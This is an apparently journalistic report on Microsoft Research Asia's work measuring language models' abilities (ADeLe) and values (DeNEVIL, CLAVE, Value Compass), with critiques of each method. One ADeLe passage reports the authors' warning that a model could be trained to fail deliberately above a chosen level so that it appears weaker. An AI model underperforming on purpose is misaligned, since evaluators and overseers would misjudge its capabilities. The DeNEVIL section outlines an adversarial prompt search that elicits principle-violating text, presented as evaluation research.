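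This is decent evidence that GPT-4o applied the guides much as the people who wrote them would, but weaker evidence that outsiders would apply them the same way, because everyone who rated the sample was on the team. Zhou and colleagues accept that some ratings will differ from human ones, but argue that using a fixed model makes the ratings cheap and repeatable. They add that the ratings should be judged partly by what they predict, because nobody has true levels to compare them with.

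The team also used GPT-4o to help remove poor questions and to grade answers alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it was one of the 15 models tested. The team then dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's own answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15.

### From success rates to abilities

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by fitting a falling curve to its success rate at each demand level. In simplified form, this is the item response curve taught at the 2024 summer institute with a steepness k added. The chance of success at demand level d is 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))), and the model's ability a is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In item response theory, researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, but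 ADeLe fixes the level beforehand, so one model's answers are enough.

Most questions require several abilities at once, so to measure level 3 in logic, for example, the team uses only questions at level 3 in logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale. This keeps questions that are hard mainly because of their chemistry out of the logic curve, but it does not isolate logic completely.

As an invented example, suppose a model correctly answers 96%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of logic questions at levels 1 to 5. Its ability in logic is 4, the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Suppose also that its ability in natural science is 2.5, with an equally steep curve, and that each new question is judged by the scale on which the model is more likely to fail.

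| Invented question | Logic | Natural science | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 16% |

If the model fails B, the likely cause is missing knowledge. This model would score about 46% on a benchmark with equal numbers of A-type and B-type questions, and about 69% on one with nine A-type questions for every B-type question. The score changes with the mix of questions even though the model's two abilities stay the same.

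In a similar case from the real data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculated that adding many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

Across the 15 models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information, and reasoning about what others think. The last result is tentative because it comes from only about 300 questions.

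The scales also showed what the benchmarks measure. A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely separate a good model from a very good one. These findings support Bernard Koch's complaint that benchmark scores are too narrow a guide, and suggest that the scores are often unclear as well.

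### Predicting the next answer

The team trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. It is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The team also tested two alternative predictors. One used word embeddings, which represent the words of a question as lists of numbers. The other was a small LLaMA model that the team had trained further on the full text of the questions.

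The table gives two averages across the 15 models for each predictor, with more accurate models counting more. The first is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, in brackets, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
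|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the LLaMA predictor, although their estimated chances are more accurate. Once the ratings exist, training with them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the LLaMA predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels rank questions better on unfamiliar material, which is what Hernández-Orallo had asked for in 2023. This result also partly answers the objection about human psychology, since levels with no bearing on machines would not predict machines' mistakes.

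The comparison does not prove that these 18 scales are the right ones, since six of them were enough for comparable predictions. The demand levels also reflect how GPT-4o interpreted each question, and GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the small LLaMA. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4o's own estimate of difficulty, made without any scales.

The results are also weaker for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study and the kind that matters most now. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ranking score for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The LLaMA predictor scored 0.70, so the scales had almost no advantage in ranking, although their estimated chances were still much closer to the truth (a gap of 0.015 against 0.095). Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. That is plausible, because o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly and left few failures to learn from.

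### Who did the work

Of the preprint's 25 authors, ten list a Cambridge affiliation, seven list Valencia and four list MSRA. Some list more than one, and Lexin Zhou, the first author, lists all three. Hernández-Orallo is the corresponding author. Zhou checked GPT-4o's ratings with Yitian Huang and Qinlin Zhao of MSRA, Yael Moros-Daval of Valencia and Seraphina Zhang of Cambridge. Two other authors came from Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Stillwell joined the author list for the *Nature* version, according to Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

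The institutions credit the work differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says that Cambridge led the study, while Microsoft Research's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia. The affiliations in the preprint fit Cambridge's account better, but they only roughly show who did what.

Besides Microsoft's grant, the authors received public money from Spain and the European Union, a scholarship funded by Open Philanthropy, and research access to models from OpenAI. The range of funders and universities makes ADeLe less dependent on Microsoft than a study by the laboratory alone would be. However, Microsoft employees helped evaluate models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake, so the work is not fully independent.

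### Newer models and further uses

All 15 models are now old, and much stronger ones have replaced o1, but anyone can run a new model on the same questions without changing the earlier results. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used ADeLe to follow models over time and found almost entirely linear trends, with no sign of a sudden change of pace. If each level really is ten times rarer among people than the one below, a straight line represents very fast progress. But no question in the set is rated above 5, which is a more serious limitation than the age of the original models because it weakens the estimates for the most capable ones. The analysis also omits several model families, including Claude, and covers only text, without tools or work as an agent.

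Zhou and colleagues had foreseen the ceiling and proposed a further guide for questions already at level 5, which would spread them over levels 5 to 10 and leave the older ratings intact. They also warned that a dishonest developer could use the public scales to train a capable model to fail above a chosen level, giving it the believable profile of a weaker one.

Other researchers can reuse the scales for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, leaving out unusualness and length, to choose smaller sets of test questions that cost less to run. GPT-4o again supplies the ratings, so the paper extends the method without testing its most doubtful step. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's co-authors hopes to add scales for propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Measuring propensities would be useful for safety but harder,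 because more of a propensity is not always better or worse. Hernández-Orallo also lists a new project with MSRA called AgentGuard.

### Ziang Xiao's collection of answers

Studies like these need a record of how each model answered each question, but few evaluators keep one. The database that Xiao began on his StarTrack visit is meant to provide such records. Xiao, Xie and Yi hope to collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of leading models' raw answers to questions in leading benchmarks.

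According to Microsoft Research Asia, the team gathers data that others have released, fills important gaps itself, and asks researchers to donate results they no longer need. Xiao compared this to "picking up all the answer sheets the world has thrown away". But models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so results from different laboratories are comparable only if the donors also kept their prompts and settings.

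The collection could provide a check on ADeLe because it takes the opposite approach. Zhou and colleagues chose their abilities in advance, whereas Xiao wants to find out which traditional psychometric models, if any, fit AI, and whether the answers reveal abilities nobody has thought to define. A related study looks for these hidden variables with interpretability techniques, which examine a model's inner workings. Xiao and Yi also analysed how AI papers cite psychological research.

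The database was still growing when MSRA described it in its call for 2026 applicants, and MSRA did not give its size or any findings. The database's value to outsiders will depend on access, which Microsoft would largely control if StarTrack's 2026 intellectual property rule already applied in 2025.

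## Joint papers on the values of language models

MSRA's papers on values study what a model favours, such as personal freedom over the customs of a group, whereas ADeLe measures what a model can do. Since 2023 the laboratory has written several of these papers with university researchers, most often from Fudan University in Shanghai.

### DeNEVIL and the gap between knowing and doing

In 2023, researchers usually tested a model's morals by asking it whether a described action was acceptable, or by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists had written for people. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) objected in *DENEVIL* that both methods test only whether a model knows the approved answer. A model may agree that bribery is wrong and still write a business plan that depends on it. Well-known questions may also be in its training data, so a good score could come from memory.

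Four of the six authors were at Fudan and two at MSRA. Shitong Duan, the first author, did the work as an MSRA intern. The team took its values from Moral Foundations Theory, in which psychologists trace moral judgements to five innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. From existing datasets it chose 522 specific principles, such as not discriminating by nationality, and built test prompts for each one:

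1. ChatGPT writes a realistic story in which someone breaks the principle, often without meaning to.
2. ChatGPT splits the story into an opening, which becomes the prompt, and an ending that contains the violation.
3. The model writes new endings that fit the opening and break the principle, and a separate classifier picks out the clearest violations.
4. The model rewrites the opening so that these endings become more likely. The search usually keeps the better opening but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck.

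The team ran the last two steps for three rounds and ended with 2,397 prompts. In the test, a model received only the opening and continued it ten times. The classifier then judged whether each continuation complied with the principle.

ChatGPT did best of the 27 models, but it still scored 70 on 1,965 of the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores meant the continuations broke the principle more often. Models that did well when asked for moral judgements did much worse when they had to write continuations. Duan and colleagues concluded that current models were not intrinsically aligned with human values.

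This goes further than the evidence. The team selected the openings because they led to violations, so the scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A novelist who continues a story about a thief isn't approving of theft, and the same may be true of a model. GPT-4 scored worse than ChatGPT, and one possible explanation in the paper is that GPT-4 writes more elaborate stories with more room for wrongdoing, in which case the test partly measures storytelling. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model's good answers about morality don't guarantee that its other writing will be consistent with them.

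As a remedy, the team trained a smaller model to write a specific moral instruction for each prompt, which cut ChatGPT's score from 70.1 to 57.6. Asking ChatGPT to criticise and revise its own text lowered the score almost as much, to 58.3.

### CLAVE's two models

Free text has no answer key, so a judge has to decide which values it expresses. *CLAVE*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Yao, Yi and Xie, proposed a judge made of two language models. All three authors worked at MSRA.

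The large model handles varied language well, but its interpretation of values is fixed. The small one is easy to train on human judgements, but new wording easily leads it to errors. CLAVE therefore uses both. The large model first extracts general "value concepts", such as discouraging illegal activity, from texts that people have labelled. When given a new text, it identifies the concepts in that text and matches them to the stored ones. The small model then uses the text, the concepts and the definition of a value to classify the text as adhering to the value, opposing it or being unrelated to it.

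The table shows percentage accuracy against the human labels. The first number in each cell is for texts like those used in training, and the second is for texts from another source.

| Judge | Social risks (two labels) | Schwartz's values (three labels) | Moral foundations (three labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 85 / 90 | 54 / 72 | 39 / 25 |
| Small Mistral model, trained | 89 / 54 | 76 / 76 | 68 / 29 |
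| CLAVE with the same Mistral model | 88 / 89 | 75 / 82 | 68 / 35 |
| Three crowd workers combined | 86 / 89 | 60 / 89 | 86 / 49 |

The small model does as well alone on familiar texts, but the large model helps on new ones, most of all for social risks. CLAVE does poorly on moral foundations, scoring 18 points below the crowd workers on familiar texts and 14 below them on new ones. The crowd workers scored 49% on the new texts, which suggests that the correct labels there are open to dispute.

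Yao and colleagues hired annotators through a vendor and involved people with at least undergraduate training in psychology or sociology. CLAVE learns how these annotators understand a value, which may be why it outperforms crowd workers on familiar texts about Schwartz's values. The texts are mainly in English, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards the concerns of English-speaking regions.

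### How Value Compass Benchmarks works

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, combined these methods in a public website that compares 33 models. It covers 27 dimensions from four systems:

- Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten, including self-direction, security, conformity, power and benevolence.
- Moral Foundations Theory has the five that DeNEVIL used.
- A system derived from language models themselves has competence, character and integrity, each divided in two.
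- A safety taxonomy has six domains of harm, which break down into 16 tasks and 66 subcategories.

Broad values supplement a list of harms because a list covers only the risks its compilers foresaw. In *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Yi (2025) presented alignment with human values as a way to reduce risk more generally.

A language model writes the test questions, and the team tunes it to maximise

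(1 − α) × D + α × I.

D measures how much the values expressed in the tested models' answers to a question differ. I measures how strongly the answers express values, which rules out questions such as "What is the boiling point of water?" The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between D and I. Each limits the other, because if every answer expressed every value, all models would look the same. When a developer releases or updates a model, the team adds it to the tested models and generates new questions. The approach comes from *Raising the Bar*, which based it on adaptive testing, where the next question depends on how the test-taker has done so far.

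A model's score on a value is the average of CLAVE's judgements over many questions and several answers to each. The questions evolve, except those for the safety taxonomy, which are fixed.

#### One question from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, the models give different answers to a question comparing innovative, experience-based learning with traditional, structured teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini favours learning by experience, for the sake of creativity and critical thinking, while DeepSeek-R1 favours standardised teaching that secures the basics.

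CLAVE's large model might reduce o3-mini's answer to a concept such as "encouraging learners to explore for themselves". The small model would then label the answer as adhering to self-direction and unrelated to, say, power. DeepSeek-R1's answer counts towards conformity. After many questions, each model being evaluated has a score on each of Schwartz's ten values.

To compare a model with a culture, Yao and colleagues take the same ten values from large surveys of people in countries such as China, Britain and the United States, then calculate how closely the model's profile correlates with each country's. A high correlation means that the model and the country's respondents rank the values similarly, even if the absolute levels differ.

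An individual user can instead choose which values matter and give each a weight. In an invented example, model A scores 80 for self-direction and 40 for conformity, while model B scores 55 and 75. If the user gives self-direction a weight of 70% and conformity 30%, A gets 68 and B gets 61. The site also offers other formulas from welfare economics, including a Rawlsian one that gives priority to the value with the lowest score. If only the lower score counts, B wins by 55 to 40. The user therefore has to decide both which values matter and how much a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

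#### Results for the models of early 2025

The findings on the Value Compass Benchmarks website are undated and cover models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these. In most of the models covered, universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction rank highest, and stimulation, hedonism and power rank lowest. This is close to the order found in surveys of people in most countries.

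Most models' values were closest to those of France, Britain and the United States, followed by China. Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, were not significantly closer to China than the other models were. The project attributes this to training data that are mostly Western or translated from English.

Many advanced models scored above 90 on the fixed safety questions, where Microsoft's small Phi-3-Medium beat o3-mini. The best model on the evolving questions about moral foundations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 68.36. Models trained to reason at length were not consistently safer than ordinary ones.

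In *AdAEM*, an ICLR conference paper, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) again generate and extend test questions automatically to bring out differences between models. They argue that older tests mostly capture the safety values that all developers train for.

### Questionnaires made for people

Evidence from outside MSRA supports its distrust of simple questionnaires. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) compared models' rankings of values under different prompts. Google's Gemini Pro ranked caring for people close to oneself third in three of the four settings shown. In the fourth, which combined prompts based on people's names with more random answers, that value fell to thirteenth, a larger shift than such changes would usually cause in a person's priorities.

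Other researchers have tried to improve the questionnaire. *Value Portrait* (2025) keeps a question only if people's answers to it correlate at 0.3 or more with their separately measured values. It then asks a model how similar each response is to its "own thoughts", and averages the results over six prompts. The correlations show that the questions reflect people's values, but it is still unclear whether they reflect a model's, because the model is still reporting on itself.

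MSRA judges a model's values by what it writes. When Yao and colleagues tested two older models, the models scored very high on moral judgements and questionnaires but much lower on written answers. However, the writing prompts were also harder because they were designed to find weaknesses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of difficulty. A fairer test would give a model the same dilemmas in both formats.

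The evolving questions have a similar problem. When DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini showed similar values on a fixed test, Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that the test was weak, partly because the models came from different countries. They may be right about the test, since scores near the maximum leave little room for differences. But the models may really have been similar, which is more plausible given the project's own finding that Chinese models are no closer to China in their values. Questions selected for disagreement are useful for showing where two models differ, but they will exaggerate how much the models differ overall.

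### A language model as judge

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) gives the most direct evidence against relying on a single AI judge. Several language models rated 10,000 texts for each value on a scale from −10 to 10. Their ratings of the same text for the same value could range from strongly negative to positive, and small changes to the prompt also changed the scores. When the models ranked texts against one another, the results were steadier and agreed better with human annotations.

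CLAVE uses labels instead of ratings, which avoids arguments over whether a text deserves a 6 or an 8. It can still make the more serious error of confusing support for a value with opposition to it. The paper's main remedy is training on human labels, which clearly helps with Schwartz's values. The accuracy figures leave much more doubt about whether it helps with moral foundations.

A text can also mention a value without endorsing it. When Gemini answered a question about Charlemagne's legal reforms, Yao and colleagues linked its answer to the value of power because it stressed control, obedience and royal authority. A historian could write the same answer because Charlemagne was a king. The question about teaching has a similar problem. A model might favour structured lessons without valuing conformity, because its training data included claims that pupils learn more from them.

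*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tries to deal with this by giving each answer two scores, one for how well the behaviour fits a value and one for whether the model endorses it. The study put 40 questionnaire items and 1,440 conflicts between values to each of ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.874 on average with the models' own ratings on the questionnaire. This is good agreement, but the accuracy of self-ratings is itself in doubt, and GPT-4o had also generated the questions.

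The strongest check on a judge would be to test whether its scores predict what a model does elsewhere. Yao and colleagues wrote that their examples validate the accuracy of the results. The later findings on the Value Compass Benchmarks site are more cautious and describe the correlations between values and behaviour as "weak".

### Countries and cultures

A country's average leaves out disagreement within the country. A model that matches the Chinese average may be far from the views of many people in China, and two countries can have similar averages while one is much more divided. The correlations are also fragile, because each rests on ten values and most countries rank those values in much the same order. A model that follows this common order will resemble every country to some extent, so the gap between France and China depends on how their rankings differ from it.

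The comparison also uses different measures for countries and models. The countries' scores come from people's answers to questionnaires, while the models' scores are CLAVE's judgements of essays. MSRA judges essays because a model's questionnaire answers may not match its conduct. People also describe themselves more kindly than they behave, so the countries' scores may have the same problem. CLAVE was trained mainly on English texts, which could add to the Western tilt. The result for Chinese models is therefore interesting but not yet secure, and a test with Chinese questions and annotators would make it much stronger.

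*ValueCompass* (2024), a separate project with almost the same name, compared five models with 112 people from seven countries in settings such as education and healthcare. People prioritized national security, which the models often rejected. Models rank security highly on MSRA's platform, but Schwartz's definition of security covers the safety of society, of relationships and of oneself, so a single score could conceal this disagreement about national security.

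Yao and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They say that reliable data are hard to find, especially for under-represented cultures, and that their work covers only a few cultures so far, though they plan to add more. Their personal weights also let a user ignore national averages.

### What the social scientists contributed

The title pages show which universities took part.

| Paper | University authors |
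|---|---|
| DeNEVIL, by Duan and colleagues | Fudan: Shitong Duan, Peng Zhang, Tun Lu, Ning Gu |
| CLAVE, by Yao, Yi and Xie | None |
| Value Compass Benchmarks, by Yao and colleagues | Fudan: Shitong Duan, Peng Zhang, Tun Lu; Tsinghua: Yuzhuo Bai, Maosong Sun; Chicago: Muhua Huang, James Evans; Renmin: Zhicheng Dou; William & Mary: Jindong Wang |

Microsoft's page for *AdAEM* lists no universities, but four of its eight authors are the Fudan researchers who wrote *DeNEVIL*. Peking University does not appear on any of the three title pages. Its documented tie to the programme is through Yu Xie, who holds a post there and lectured at MSRA in 2025.

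Social science has shaped these papers mostly through its literature. The lists of values come from Shalom Schwartz and the psychologists behind Moral Foundations Theory, and the countries' scores come from survey researchers. None of them is a co-author. Adaptive testing had a deeper influence, because it changed how the team writes its questions. So did annotators trained in psychology or sociology, whose labels were used to train CLAVE to recognize when a text expresses a value.

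The clearest case of a humanities scholar contributing to the method is a 2024 paper by Pablo Biedma, Yi, Linus Huang, Sun and Xie, which derived a value system from language models. Huang, the humanities scholar, was a StarTrack visitor that year. Psychologists have long looked for the structure of human personality in the words people use to describe one another, and the paper applied this approach to models. This is a better answer than another human questionnaire to the objection that human values may not fit machines.

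Evans appears to be the only senior social scientist who co-wrote Value Compass Benchmarks. The paper doesn't specify what he or Muhua Huang contributed. In his 2024 lecture, Evans had warned MSRA's researchers that models' answers vary less than people's. The platform compares models with cultures using averages for both, so it cannot detect that difference.
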